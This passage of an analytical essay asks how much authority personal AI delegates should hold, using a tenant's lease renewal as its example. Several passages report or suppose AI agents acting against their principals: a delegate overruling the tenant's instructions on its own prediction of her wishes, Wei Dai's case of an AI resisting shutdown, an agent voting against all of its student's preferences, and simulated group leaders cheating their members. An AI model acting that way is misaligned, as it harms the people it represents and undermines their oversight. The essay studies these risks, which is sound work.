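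The opinions give some reason to doubt that the other 83 were happy with what their agents wrote. Low and colleagues scored how similar the opinions within each discussion were, with higher scores meaning more alike. Opinions that agents wrote alone averaged 0.745, while those written after an interview on the topic averaged 0.649. In the most extreme discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written without the user began with the same four words. Opinions from agents that ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, were just as similar, at 0.747, and agents with longer files on their users didn't write more distinctive opinions.

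Low and colleagues suspect that the model's own view of a topic was replacing the user's. The evidence is only suggestive, because just 33 opinions came from topic interviews and similar opinions could also reflect real agreement between people.

Even a user who does return can fix only part of the problem. Her correction usually updates the agent's memory, which changes what it says in future but not the opinions it has already submitted elsewhere. She would have to find and correct each of those herself, and this becomes more work as the agent does more for her.

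Low and Duys, in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, conclude that getting people to return was at least as hard as representing them or combining their views. They had designed the revision feature as an afterthought. They also point out that people have little reason to check an agent when the outcome won't change anything, so the eight in 91 may understate how many would check a delegate that handled their rent. The tenant would have more reason to check, but she could undo much less of what her delegate had done.

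### Who wrote the limits

A mandate gives the tenant control only if it contains her decisions, and in all three systems someone else has a large part in writing it. In AP2 the agent drafts the mandate and the buyer signs it. The protocol even allows the signing key to belong to the company that provides the agent. On Habermolt the agent chooses the interview questions. Low and Duys note that a parent will lean towards banning social media for under-15s if the agent asks about children's mental health online, but against a ban if it asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online. A delegate that asks the tenant "What is the most you could pay?" will probably get a higher ceiling than one that asks what she would like to pay.

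Users who write their own rules don't always write good ones either. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that allowed it to run shell commands without asking. According to Anthropic, 5% allowed any command, and another 43% wrote rules broad enough to allow nearly any command. Yan's study tests more directly whether rules written by ordinary users protect people.

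Armesto and Kolb argue that an explicit envelope at least turns a hidden assumption into a visible gap that someone can fill. This seems right, and it is an advantage over a vague instruction. But they also stress that "authorised" means only that an act follows the rules in force, and those rules can be bad.

### When the limits no longer fit

Suppose the tenant sets her ceiling at $1,600 when similar flats cost $1,620. Three weeks later the landlord's new building opens nearby and rents fall to $1,450. Her delegate renews the lease at $1,590, which is within its mandate, and nothing prompts it to ask her.

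If rents had risen to $1,700 instead, every offer would have been over the ceiling and the delegate would have come back to her. A delegate that asks for help only when it reaches a limit will therefore raise questions about limits that have become too tight, but not about those that have become too loose. This is a serious gap, because the loose limits are the ones that let a delegate do damage.

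Expiry dates help, and AP2's specification recommends that an open mandate last no longer than the agent needs for its task. A tenant whose mandate ended after a fortnight would have had to look at the ceiling again, though she might have renewed it without much thought. For changes she can foresee, a better rule would tell the agent to ask her whenever its own evidence showed that local rents had moved more than, say, 5% since she set the ceiling.

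*Avatar Intelligence* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) leaves this job to the person. At the most autonomous stage of its plan for personal agents, people mainly audit what has happened, settle disputes and update the agent's policies, and they can withdraw the agent's authority at any time. Current products allow less autonomy. Meta's Muse, for example, asks for permission before sending messages or making purchases.

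The same paper proposes scoring agents as *U* − λ*P*, where *U* is the net value an agent delivers, *P* is the burden of overseeing it, and λ is the weight given to that burden. All the time a person spends checking therefore counts against the agent. The score makes sense if *U* captures every mistake, including unnoticed ones. In practice, a delegate that overpays by $140 a month without telling the tenant might score better than one that interrupts the tenant to ask.

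### Whether an automated reviewer is human control

Armesto and Kolb point out that institutions already delegate by approving rules instead of individual actions. A shop owner who forbids refunds above $100 controls refunds, even if a till enforces the rule while she sleeps. By the same reasoning, a checker carries out the tenant's decision when it stops the delegate from revealing her income. AP2's checks are a good example, since comparing a price with a ceiling requires almost no interpretation.

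Auto mode's classifier has more to decide. It judges what is destructive and what the user intended, and Anthropic, which also built the agent, chose most of what it looks for. A user who has never added a rule is relying on the company's view of acceptable risk. That may protect her better than reviewing commands herself, since in Anthropic's trial the classifier blocked 89% of planted dangerous commands and human testers blocked 13.6%. But it also gives her less control, just as a teenager has less control when a parent vets purchases, even if the vetting prevents some bad ones.

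An AI reviewer may also miss the same problems as the AI it reviews, particularly if one company trained both. Supporters of supervised delegation accept AI reviewers because people can't check everything, but they still want people to keep evaluating the results. The tenant would look at what her delegate's reviewer blocked and allowed, and change its rules when she disagreed. She could then fairly claim to control the delegate through the reviewer. But she would have to keep coming back, and 83 of Habermolt's 91 users never came back to correct an opinion.

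## The case for broad authority, so that individuals can keep up

A delegate with a narrow mandate has to stop and ask whenever something happens that its principal didn't foresee, which the landlord's AI staff seldom have to do. People who favour broad authority think this difference will largely decide who gets what. They would give the tenant's delegate a standing aim, such as keeping her well housed at a price she can afford, and let it choose what to offer, when to walk away and what to sign. She could still replace it or switch it off, but she would be out of the loop for most of its acts.

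The argument has four steps:

1. In markets and in politics, a party's share depends partly on how well and how quickly it acts.
2. Central organisations will let AI act without waiting for a person, because those that wait will lose ground to those that don't.
3. Against such organisations, a delegate that has to wait will do worse than an equally capable one that doesn't.
4. So people will keep their share only if their delegates may act about as freely as the organisations' AI does.

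Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, writes in the Free Systems essay *Building Political Superintelligence* (2026) that AI in government promises speed and scale, and that requiring a person to sign off on every decision would lose both. But he wants researchers to find out where human oversight is essential and where people can relax it.

Another reason to let a delegate finish what it starts is that many deals are too small to be worth a person's attention. If a builder would pay the tenant $12 to use her parking space for a day, reading a request about it might take more of her attention than the money is worth. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, imagines agents that cut transaction costs, the costs of finding someone to deal with, agreeing terms and enforcing them. In an Anthropic experiment that Free Systems' *Training AI to Govern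 for Us* (2026) describes, agents acting for 69 employees struck 186 deals worth roughly $4,000 in all, or a little over $20 each on average.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, presents an argument that people could keep their share of influence when competing with AI. Suppose unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals people don't share, controls 1% of resources and humans control the other 99%. If the humans divide into 99 groups, and each group acquires influence as effectively as the AI does, then by symmetry each should end up with as much influence as the AI, which leaves humans with 99%.

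The strategy-stealing assumption, named after an argument in game theory, is that whatever strategy an unaligned AI might use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has a matching strategy that gains about as much "flexible influence". Like money, flexible influence can be used later for whatever people turn out to want. An aligned AI doesn't need to watch its rival to find the matching strategy, because it can run the same search for good plans.

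Christiano builds on a theorem in Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. In her model, players divide a fixed total of 1, and the game treats them all alike. For any whole number *k* greater than 1, a coalition with at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players can secure an expected share of at least (*k* − 1)/*k* if it knows the opposition's policy. The coalition forms *k* − 1 groups, each as large as the opposition, and each group independently follows the opposition's policy. Because the game is symmetric, every group has the same expected share as the opposition, so the opposition can expect at most 1/*k*. Setting *k* to 100 gives Christiano's 99%.

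The groups don't have to coordinate with each other, but the members of each one must coordinate as well as the opposition does. To match the landlord, a group of tenants would therefore have to act as a single party. The theorem also protects only majorities. Taylor describes a game in which each player picks a number, and those who picked the most popular number share the prize. A majority that secretly agrees on a random number takes nearly everything. So the theorem is somewhat reassuring for people who together still hold most of the resources, but not for a tenant acting alone.

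The symmetry is a strong assumption because it requires each human group to have AI as capable as its rival's and to be free to use a good plan once its AI finds one. An agent that waits three hours for its user to answer breaks the symmetry, even if it otherwise matches the rival's agent.

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. Six of them matter for delegation, and the tenant's case gives an example of each:

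- Aligning AI may be hard. Developers can more easily train an AI to raise rental income, which they can measure, than to find a home the tenant will be glad to live in.
- Institutions have the same problem. Members of a tenants' association may struggle to keep it working for them, while a company can judge its managers by profit.
- Some parties are reckless. A company that skips checks can move sooner, and careful people can match its speed only by taking risks they would rather avoid.
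- Simple goals make it easier to unite. The landlord's AI staff serve one goal, but 500 tenants have 500 sets of priorities.
- People are open to persuasion. A good delegate won't help much if the landlord's AI can talk the tenant into overruling it.
- Bargaining power depends on what each side can bear to lose. The landlord can survive an empty flat for a month more easily than the tenant can survive without a home. Taylor's model leaves out threats of this kind, because its total is fixed.

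Broad authority mainly helps with speed and unity, because delegates that don't have to ask permission can respond and join forces quickly. It does nothing to align them, and it makes a badly aligned delegate more dangerous. Christiano still judged the assumption mostly true, although at least one reviewer of his post thought it mostly false after reading the same list.

### Wei Dai's objection

An AI agent can match a rival's plan only if its user lets it. In the discussion under Christiano's post, Wei Dai, who writes on AI alignment, argues that this creates a conflict between safety and long-term success. Christiano wants AI to be corrigible, which includes respecting the user's short-term preferences and letting the user stay in control. But users make mistakes. An AI that defers to those mistakes will do worse than one that understands the user's goals and plans how to achieve them with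 superhuman skill, especially when other AIs are ready to exploit the errors. A user may also block a subtle plan because she doesn't understand it.

Wei Dai gives the example of playing chess against a superhuman AI. You might know that your opponent is getting into better positions but be unable to stop it unless you handed all your moves to another AI that plays directly to win, which would mean giving up any preferences you had about how to win.

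Christiano replies that he means broader preferences than Wei Dai supposes. He has in mind an instruction like "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want" rather than "Start a car company." An AI with that instruction can plan as far ahead as any rival, build up a strong position and ask the user later what to do with it. He also means preferences on reflection, roughly what the user would want after thinking it through, which may differ from what she would say if asked now. If she would agree that a rival is gathering more useful resources, her AI serves her by gathering them too.

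Wei Dai suspected that the meaning of "short-term preferences" was shifting between a narrow sense that made the AI look safe and a broad one that made it look competitive. The two never fully settled this.

Christiano's reply deals with much of the competitiveness problem, but the delegate still acts on a prediction about its principal. Suppose the tenant tells her delegate to stay friendly with the landlord, and it predicts that on reflection she would rather threaten to leave. A supervised delegate would do as she said, but one that followed its prediction would make the threat, and even if her rent came down, she couldn't tell whether it had understood her or overruled her. Wei Dai raised a similar worry about a user who tries to shut down an AI that thinks she would, on reflection, want it to keep running. Christiano acknowledged that people may want to enforce corrigibility in all cases,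 as a safeguard.

Asking the user later also works better for some acts than for others. The tenant's delegate can save money, collect offers from other landlords and earn a good reference without knowing much about her, because all of these give her more options. Signing a twelve-month lease leaves her with fewer. With the ten-minute offer, the delegate therefore has to guess what she wants just when Christiano's approach would favour keeping her options open.

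### Delegates as a remedy for gradual disempowerment

In January 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues described a wider danger they called gradual disempowerment. Even if no AI seizes power, people lose influence bit by bit as machines become the more competitive choice for work, decisions, art and even companionship, and institutions depend less on people. Among other remedies, Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing AI delegates that can advocate faithfully for people and keep up better with the competition that is replacing humans.

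The case for broad authority depends on the need to keep up, because a delegate that drafts everything and waits for approval could still be perfectly faithful. Kulveit has since come to doubt that broad authority would be enough, partly because corporations' AIs can coordinate more easily than individuals' AIs, as he argues in *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* (2025).

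Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, is more hopeful. In *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)* (2025), he argues that the problem would be mostly resolved if everyone had an aligned and competitive AI representative before they lost their power. The representative would advise people and act for them under their direction. It could invest their savings as well as other investors do, and warn them if voters were about to lose control of a democracy. It would also tell them when they seemed to be making a mistake by their own standards, unless they asked it not to. Greenblatt says people could then "strategy steal effectively".

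Hall also proposes mandatory interoperability, which would require AI companies to let other firms retrain their models in depth. Those firms could then compete to offer the version most loyal to its user. This matters because anyone who gives an agent broad authority is trusting whoever controls the underlying model. Hall asks what an agent would do if its user told it to file a complaint against the company that built its model.

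Greenblatt spent about an hour and a half on his post and calls its proposals quick guesses. One commenter objected to the timing. While AI is still limited, results depend on the skill, money and attention of the people using it, and a large company's legal team has more of all three than a busy worker. By the time AI is good enough that those differences don't matter, the worker may already have lost his job to it and have nothing left to bargain with.

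This is a good objection to relying on representatives alone. Authority lets a delegate use whatever bargaining power its principal has, but it can't create any. The tenant has more bargaining power than the worker because the landlord would lose money on an empty flat.

### Delegates in politics

The tenant's rent also depends on laws she has little time to keep up with. Hall would like every citizen to have a "tireless, automated delegate" that watches council meetings, claims benefits they never applied for and files comments on proposed regulations. In *One Person, One Bot*, Lavi (2025) goes further and proposes giving each citizen an AI agent as a political delegate, so that societies could return to direct democracy.

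AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from a book by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, describes how this might develop. At first, an assistant advises people on candidates and ballot measures. Later it votes for them, asking only when their past votes and conversations don't make their position clear. Ballots could then have hundreds of items. In the most radical version, millions of proxies debate and vote in a single legislature, and each asks its user to step in on the issues she cares about most.

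Divya Siddarth, who runs the Collective Intelligence Project, bases her case on power rather than convenience. In *AI + Democracy* (2025), she observes that organisations usually consult the public voluntarily, so people have little leverage if an organisation ignores their answers. She therefore wants personal agents to become part of democracy's infrastructure. If automated systems make decisions about people, those people should have representatives that help them "choose, negotiate and exit". The tenant gains more from a delegate that can find her another flat than from a survey about the landlord's pricing rules. Siddarth adds that someone would have to test how faithfully agents represent people's preferences, and that checking them must take little effort because people don't love participating.

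These proposals mix three kinds of authority: a delegate can advise its principal, represent her to others, or bind her.

| What the delegate does | In politics | In the lease renewal | If it gets her wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises her | Recommends a vote on a ballot measure | Tells her that $1,590 is a fair rent | She can ignore it |
| Represents her | Argues for a rent cap at a council hearing | Tells the landlord she might accept a longer lease | She can correct it, but others have already heard it |
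| Binds her | Casts her vote, or promises it in a deal | Signs the lease | She is committed unless the rules or the other side let her out |

Speed justifies giving an agent binding authority only where a quick commitment is worth more than a slow one. Elections mostly aren't like this, since a vote cast in the first minute counts the same as one cast in the last. A voter with hundreds of ballot items struggles to find the time to think about them all. She might sensibly let a delegate vote on the ones she cares least about, but she would do so because her attention is limited, not because the votes need to be cast quickly, and she could still take a week to decide the rest.

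Speed starts to matter when delegates make deals with one another. Hall's lab, Free Systems, tried this with thirty Stanford undergraduates. Each student trained an agent, mostly by discussing their views with it, and the agent then voted on ten shareholder proposals that the student had already voted on. The agents matched their students' votes 62% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Two agents matched on all ten proposals.

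The agents then entered a simulated legislature, where each had 100 tokens to trade for votes on three divisive proposals. Software enforced every deal, and students could watch but not veto. One agent sold its vote on the proposal its student cared about least and used the tokens on issues he cared about more. The student said this matched his actual preferences. Another agent voted against all of its student's preferences and gave no clear reason.

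The study covered one class, the tokens had no real value, and the agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that newer ones have long since surpassed. A stronger model would probably do better. But Hall and his colleagues found that almost none of the agents had learned how strongly their students felt or what the students would trade away. An agent needs this information to make good deals for someone, and the students weren't always sure of their own views.

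Schneier and Sanders worry about that too. They argue that people form political preferences through education, discussion and debate, so citizens who let proxies argue for them may have fewer convictions for the proxies to represent. For now, they want AI to help people take part in politics, which is much closer to advice than to binding authority.

### The powers the tenant would have to give

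On this view, the tenant's delegate must be able to sign, reject, join other tenants and appoint further agents.

Broad authority would let the delegate sign terms the renter never considered. Suppose the landlord offers an eighteen-month lease at $1,540 a month, with a right to leave after nine months, and the offer expires in ten minutes. Her existing mandate doesn't allow these terms, but with broad authority, the delegate could weigh the lower rent against what it knows of her plans and accept.

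The power to reject matters more for ending the talks than for turning down short offers, which lapse anyway. A delegate that must ask before it walks away can't credibly threaten to do so. But with sixty days left on the lease, the tenant could lose her home if the delegate walks away. Broad authority can also weaken a delegate's position. If it can go above $1,600, the landlord may test how much higher it will go, whereas a $1,600 limit would give the landlord no reason to push for $1,650.

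The tenant could gain the most by joining other tenants. A joint refusal needs 300 approvals, which could arrive within a minute instead of over several days if the delegates can commit their principals without asking them first. But the refusal will hold only if each delegate can also promise that its principal won't take a separate deal. If the landlord then offered $1,450 to the first fifty tenants who break away, the tenant's delegate would have to turn down a rent lower than she pays now, for the sake of neighbours she may never have met.

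Finally, the landlord can put more AI staff on a negotiation whenever it likes. To match this, the tenant's delegate would need to appoint agents of its own, perhaps one to search for other flats and another to check the repairs clause. These agents would use part of her authority even though she never chose them, and her instructions could become less accurate each time one agent passed them to another. At a minimum, the delegate shouldn't be able to give these agents powers that it doesn't have, and cancelling its authority should cancel theirs.

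Even if the delegate had all four powers, copying the landlord would be riskier for the tenant than for the landlord. If unsupervised AI makes a serious mistake in one lease out of a hundred, a company with 4,000 leases can expect about forty bad ones and budget for them. The tenant has no other leases to offset a bad one. She might reasonably choose a slower delegate even if she expected to pay slightly more rent on average. Alternatively, the law could give tenants three days to cancel any lease that an AI agent signed for them. Her delegate could then take the ten-minute offer, and she would still have time to read the lease.

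## The case that no level of personal delegation is enough

A three-day right to cancel would protect the tenant however much authority her delegate had, because it would limit what the landlord can do. People who hold the fourth view think she needs this kind of protection and that no setting on her delegate can replace it. Kulveit, who had co-written the recommendation to develop AI delegates, argued for this view in June 2025.

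He first asks who else would get a delegate. To illustrate, he supposes that people now hold 60% of the power to shape events, and that companies and states hold 20% each. If every person gets a loyal delegate and the organisations get nothing, people gain. But organisations will use AI too, and they can pay for much more of it. The tenant's delegate might run on a cheap model while the landlord's runs on the best one available.

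Large companies already hire better lawyers than tenants do, but Kulveit thinks AI could greatly increase their advantage, because today both sides think with human brains. A brain is good at running one person but much worse at running a company, which has to divide its thinking among many employees and loses information and time when they communicate. A person can sometimes outsmart a large company because she is really up against one employee. AI removes the company's handicap, so she will probably lose if its model is better than hers.

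Even if the law barred companies from using stronger models than the tenant's, they could still run more copies, and those copies could share information and strategy. Before they could coordinate the same way, the delegates of 500 tenants would have to solve a collective action problem, in which everyone gains if all hold out but each is tempted to settle separately.

Kulveit still wants people to have delegates. He thinks they help at the margin, and he prefers a world with them to one where only companies and states are well represented. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) supports him on this. In its experiment, 243 people played bargaining games in groups of three, with an AI that advised them, one that commented on their moves, or one that bargained for them. Only access to the AI that bargained for them significantly raised the groups' total gains, though just 19% of participants preferred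 it.

He also admits that nobody has a good theory of how differences in capability affect bargaining. His research group tried to study this experimentally but had to stop almost entirely for lack of money. Others have since run such experiments.

### What a weaker delegate costs

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes the office market in which agents traded for 69 employees. The company ran four versions of the market at once. In two, Claude Opus 4.5, then its frontier model, represented everybody. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Nobody could step in once trading began. Only one of the all-Opus markets led to real exchanges.

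In the mixed markets, people with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. Opus sold one broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

The people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. Participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their Haiku results. A tenant who judges her agent by how happy she is with the lease could therefore miss a real loss.

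Better instructions may not make up for her weaker model. In Anthropic's market, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices once the analysis controlled for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices. *Agentic Interactions* does find that people differ in "machine fluency", the ability to get an agent to pursue their aims, but a company can hire people who have it, adding to its other advantages.

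Earlier models showed a similar gap. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models bargain over electronics, vehicles and property, using DeepSeek-R1 bargaining with itself as the baseline for an even match. Compared with that baseline, weaker models paid roughly 2% more when buying from DeepSeek-R1 and received 9.5% less on average when selling to it. An extra 2% on a monthly rent of $1,590 would cost the tenant about $380 a year. All of these models are now badly out of date, so the direction of the gap is more informative than its size.

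Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, found a more complicated pattern in 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Within OpenAI's range, the stronger model did better in either role. The smaller GPT-5-mini got 35.2% of the joint gains when it bought from GPT-5.2, while GPT-5.2 got 52.3% when it bought from GPT-5-mini. Between companies, capability predicted results poorly. Alibaba's best model kept only 27.3% of the gains when it sold to its rivals' best models. Raising GPT-5.2's reasoning effort shortened negotiations but didn't change the split, so the study doesn't support the idea that more computing during the talks wins a larger share.

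Patience, meaning how little an agent's side would lose from delay under its instructions, mattered most. The experimental design explained only about 15% of the variation in how the gains were split, and patience accounted for 90% of that. When OpenAI's models bargained with each other, buyers got about 67% of the gains if they were the patient side and about 26% if the seller was.

A tenant sixty days from losing her home is the more impatient side in a negotiation with her landlord, whichever model she uses. Liang and Xu note that she can set her agent's patience separately from her own, so she could tell it to bargain as if she had months. It is doubtful that this would work on a landlord who knows when her lease ends, since the agents in the experiments knew each other's patience.

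A weak delegate can also lose by saying too much. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tested 17 downloadable models in disputes over refunds, bills, deposits and similar matters. The other side, usually an institution, followed a script. The models revealed their user's limit in 2% to 80% of cases. Liu also took a simple rule-based agent that captured 70% of the available gain on average and found that it captured none after one sentence disclosing its limit was added. Liu notes that AI counterparties often fail to exploit such a slip, so this result is close to a worst case.

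The gap between cheap and expensive models may shrink, but the landlord could still keep an advantage. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) reports that smaller downloadable models have often matched expensive ones within a year, and that on some common measures, models trained on a constant budget catch up in the long run. But the landlord needs only a small lead when it matters, and can test several models on thousands of leases and keep whichever bargains best. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) treats the number of agents a party has as a separate source of inequality. Cheap models wouldn't remove that inequality if the landlord could still run more agents.

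These experiments support Kulveit's claim that weaker delegates get worse terms. The weaker side lost nearly everything only against Liu's script, but a small loss on every deal is enough for gradual disempowerment if it continues for long enough.

### People with nothing to trade

The objection to Greenblatt's proposal is that a worker who has lost his job to AI has nothing left to bargain with. This objection applies however capable his delegate is.

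Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues (2026), in *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations*, tested something close to this. In each of 1,049 negotiations among fifteen agents, one agent asked for money from another that had $100 and instructions to keep it. How much changed hands depended far more on the identity of the agent holding the money, which explained 47% of the variation, than on the identity of the agent asking, which explained 2%. Without the most extreme agents, the figures were 22% and 4%.

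Some holders did give money away, but an owner can train them not to. When Sadab and colleagues trained a small model to imitate two holders that never lost money, its losses fell from 95% to 1%. A company could do the same with an agent that was too generous to tenants.

The tenant still has something to trade, and so do citizens as long as governments depend on their votes, taxes or work. The objection is therefore stronger against a plan that hands out delegates late than against one that uses them early to defend what gives people bargaining power.

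### One agent each, or one agent for everyone

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) built 77 scenarios in which several users needed the same scarce thing, to test how well separate delegates coordinate. In some runs a single coordinator served everyone, while in others each user had their own agent and the agents could usually message each other. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 with messages allowed.

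| Shared resource | What the score measures | One agent for everyone | One agent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' computing budget | Value of completed jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Programmers' release deadline | Value of code changes merged in time, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| A clinic's full calendar | Urgent patients seen in time, with the displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% |

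In a fourth setting, groups ordered food or booked trips together, and one user had a special request. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the separate agents did.

The causes were often mundane. In the computing-budget setting, many agents did nothing, especially in larger teams. In teams of four, 66% of Claude Sonnet 5 agents acted at some point, compared with only 10% in teams of sixteen. In the group orders, agents often checked out before reading their messages. The agent placing the order had been sent the request in at least 94% of cases but had it in view at checkout in only 47% to 67%.

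Better rules closed much of the gap. Three extra instructions, including one to book the patient before ending the call, raised the clinic's separate agents from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator. In the computing-budget setting, teams of four and eight also beat the coordinator once they had a lead agent instructed to rank jobs by value. Software that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages fixed 73.1% of failed Opus 5 group orders, compared with 45.5% for simply rerunning them.

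So separate delegates start with a disadvantage, as Kulveit says, but it isn't fixed. The experiments also had no opponent, whereas tenants' delegates would have to agree on rules while the landlord offered some of them side deals. Paliskara and colleagues warn that real shared workspaces may lack both a lead and clear guidance. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, use a game-theoretic model to show that when everyone designs an agent to serve their own interests, the result can be bad for all of them. They propose mediators that change the incentives.

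In a simulated consultancy and a simulated software team, Anthropic found that groups of agents with a common goal reached more effective but less ethical solutions than a single agent. A corporate landlord's AI staff might therefore be better coordinated than the tenants' delegates but less scrupulous.

### Sharing a delegate

Tenants could share one agent, much as workers bargain through a union. A tenants' union with a single agent could compare every offer, afford a better model and threaten to leave several hundred flats empty. But whoever ran the shared agent would then have power over the members.

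Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis (2026), in *The Delegation Dilemma*, calculate how large such a group can grow before the threat of leaving stops protecting its members. In their model, a group of *m* members shares a fixed running cost κ equally, and each member except the leader loses ℓ by giving up control. Joining is worthwhile only if the saving covers that loss:

κ − κ/*m* ≥ ℓ.

The leader can cheat a member by taking *d* from them in every round. The member is locked in for *L* rounds and then leaves with probability α. If they leave, the leader's own share of the running cost rises by κ/(*m*(*m* − 1)). With δ as the probability that the game continues after each round, the leader has no reason to cheat if

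αδ<sup>*L*</sup> × κ/(*m*(*m* − 1)) ≥ *d*(1 − δ<sup>*L*</sup>).

The left side is what the leader would later lose if the member left, and the right side is what the leader gains by cheating until then. The left side shrinks quickly as the group grows, because each member matters less to the leader. With the values Mukhopadhyay and colleagues use in their simulations (κ = 1, ℓ = 0.6, *d* = 0.4, δ = 0.99, *L* = 5 and α = 1), a group needs at least three members to be worth joining, but with more than seven the leader gains by cheating. If the same values applied to 500 tenants, they would need at least 72 groups, and at least 43 leaders would have to agree for 300 tenants to refuse together.

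Mukhopadhyay and colleagues then ran ten simulations, each with 30 agents using GPT-6 Luna, a small OpenAI model. An agent could lead a group, join one or stay alone. A cheated member always left at the next opportunity. Groups kept forming, growing, losing members and forming again. Leaders took 91.9% of the total gains from grouping in the runs that began with everyone separate. In the runs that began with everyone under one leader, they took 104.4%, so members as a whole were worse off than if they had stayed alone.

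Losing members often didn't deter leaders, who could recruit replacements. Using a more capable model didn't help either, since the larger GPT-6 Sol, shown the same situations, chose to start cheating someone in 41.8% of them, compared with 31.8% for Luna.

These agents were playing for themselves in a game that rewarded cheating, so the results don't predict how a tenants' union would behave. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues add that audits, legal penalties and members leaving together could keep larger groups honest. But even an honest union might accept a higher rent in return for faster repairs because most members want that, even though the tenant would rather pay less.

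### Making speed worth less

Rules can also reduce the advantage of being fast. Most stock exchanges process orders one at a time as they arrive, so a firm that reacts a tiny fraction of a second sooner can trade at an outdated price before anyone corrects it. In 2015, the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, treat them as simultaneous and match them at a single price. A firm would gain nothing by arriving first within the interval, so firms would have to compete on price.

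Where people need to approve what their delegates do, the interval could be much longer. If several delegates apply for the same flat, a rule could require the landlord to collect applications until Friday noon and consider them together. For renewals, the law could require every offer to stay open for two days, which would end the ten-minute offer and give the tenant time to approve every message.

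The drawback is that everyone waits, including someone who needs a home tonight. A landlord that must hold an offer open for two days may also set the rent a little higher in case the market moves. And the rule affects only speed, so the landlord would keep its stronger model and its knowledge of thousands of other leases.

The three-day right to cancel is a cooling-off period that makes nobody wait. Consumers in the European Union already have 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases, though the right doesn't cover renting a home. If a new tenant could cancel within three days, the landlord might lose about $157 in rent on a flat at $1,590 a month, and would probably recover some of that from other tenants. Delegates could also abuse the right by signing five leases and keeping the best. Renewals would be cheaper to protect, because the tenant is still living in the flat and paying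 rent. In either case, the right helps only people who read the lease before the period ends.

### A state that acts for its citizens

Kulveit's best guess is that people need "something like a state" aligned with empowering its citizens. For the tenant, this might mean a public agency whose AI checks every large landlord's leases, or a law that gives everyone a competent delegate.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) describes two such proposals, a guaranteed basic level of service and a system of credentials that would restrict agents to dealing with others of similar capability. The credentials would keep the tenant's cheap agent from facing the landlord's best model. But they would also keep her from renting the flat, unless the law made the landlord provide a weaker agent.

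Public provision concentrates power even more than a union does. Commenters on Greenblatt's post also worried that the powerful would try to capture any central system that gave everyone a loyal AI. A government could make the reasonable demand that the AI obey the law before its user, and then rewrite the law. Kulveit's argument makes this worry harder to dismiss, because he counts states among the organisations whose AI may outcompete people's. His post doesn't explain how citizens would keep the state acting in their interests.

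### Who decides what a delegate can do

A delegate also needs a way to use the authority its principal gives it. Suppose the landlord accepts replies only through its own website, which has one button to accept an offer and one to decline. Even if the tenant gives her delegate full authority to negotiate, it can't make a counter-offer.

Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, compare four older kinds of software that were supposed to act for users and trace who ended up setting the software's limits.

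| Software | Who decided early on | Who decides now | What users still have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad blockers | Volunteers who kept public lists of what to block | Google, for its Chrome browser, with standards from an industry coalition it co-founded | Full blocking in some other browsers, such as Firefox |
| Recommender systems | The platforms | The platforms, under some European rules | A legal right in Europe to a feed not based on profiling, which platforms have implemented poorly |
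| Robo-advisers, which invest people's savings | Firms, under existing financial regulation | Firms, which choose the questionnaires and default investments, under regulators' rules | Formal ways to challenge the rules |
| Spam filters | Volunteers who debated their blocklists in public | Large email providers, using private data | Much cleaner inboxes, but little say in what the filters block |

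In 2019 Google announced a redesign of Chrome extensions that limited ad blockers without banning them. Previously an extension could inspect each request a page made and stop it. Under the new design, it had to give the browser a limited set of rules in advance, so Chrome could no longer run the volunteers' lists in full. Google cited security and performance, perhaps sincerely, but a company that sells advertising had decided how well its users could block ads.

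Spam filtering shows that users can get better results while losing influence. Across four cases, Gamba and colleagues find that people kept the ability to challenge decisions where outsiders could see the relevant information, had infrastructure that the dominant companies didn't control, and had a formal procedure for objecting. But better classifiers could plausibly explain what happened to spam filters instead, and the four cases can't show whether cleaner inboxes required excluding outsiders. All four are also from the United States and Europe.

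For AI agents, many of these decisions now concern the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside services. Anthropic released it in November 2024 and later donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation. Anyone can propose a change and read the technical discussions. But a board of companies that includes Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic controls the foundation's budget and membership rules, and organisations representing users have no formal standing. Gamba and colleagues want to give these organisations formal standing and a way to challenge a specification that harms users. They also want agents to owe users a duty like the one financial advisers owe their clients.

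*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* argues, more hopefully, that agents could greatly reduce the power that online platforms already have over their users. The protocol's openness gives some support for this, since the tenant can run her own agent and connect it to any service that accepts it. But most people use agents that run on a provider's servers, and the provider decides which services those agents may contact.

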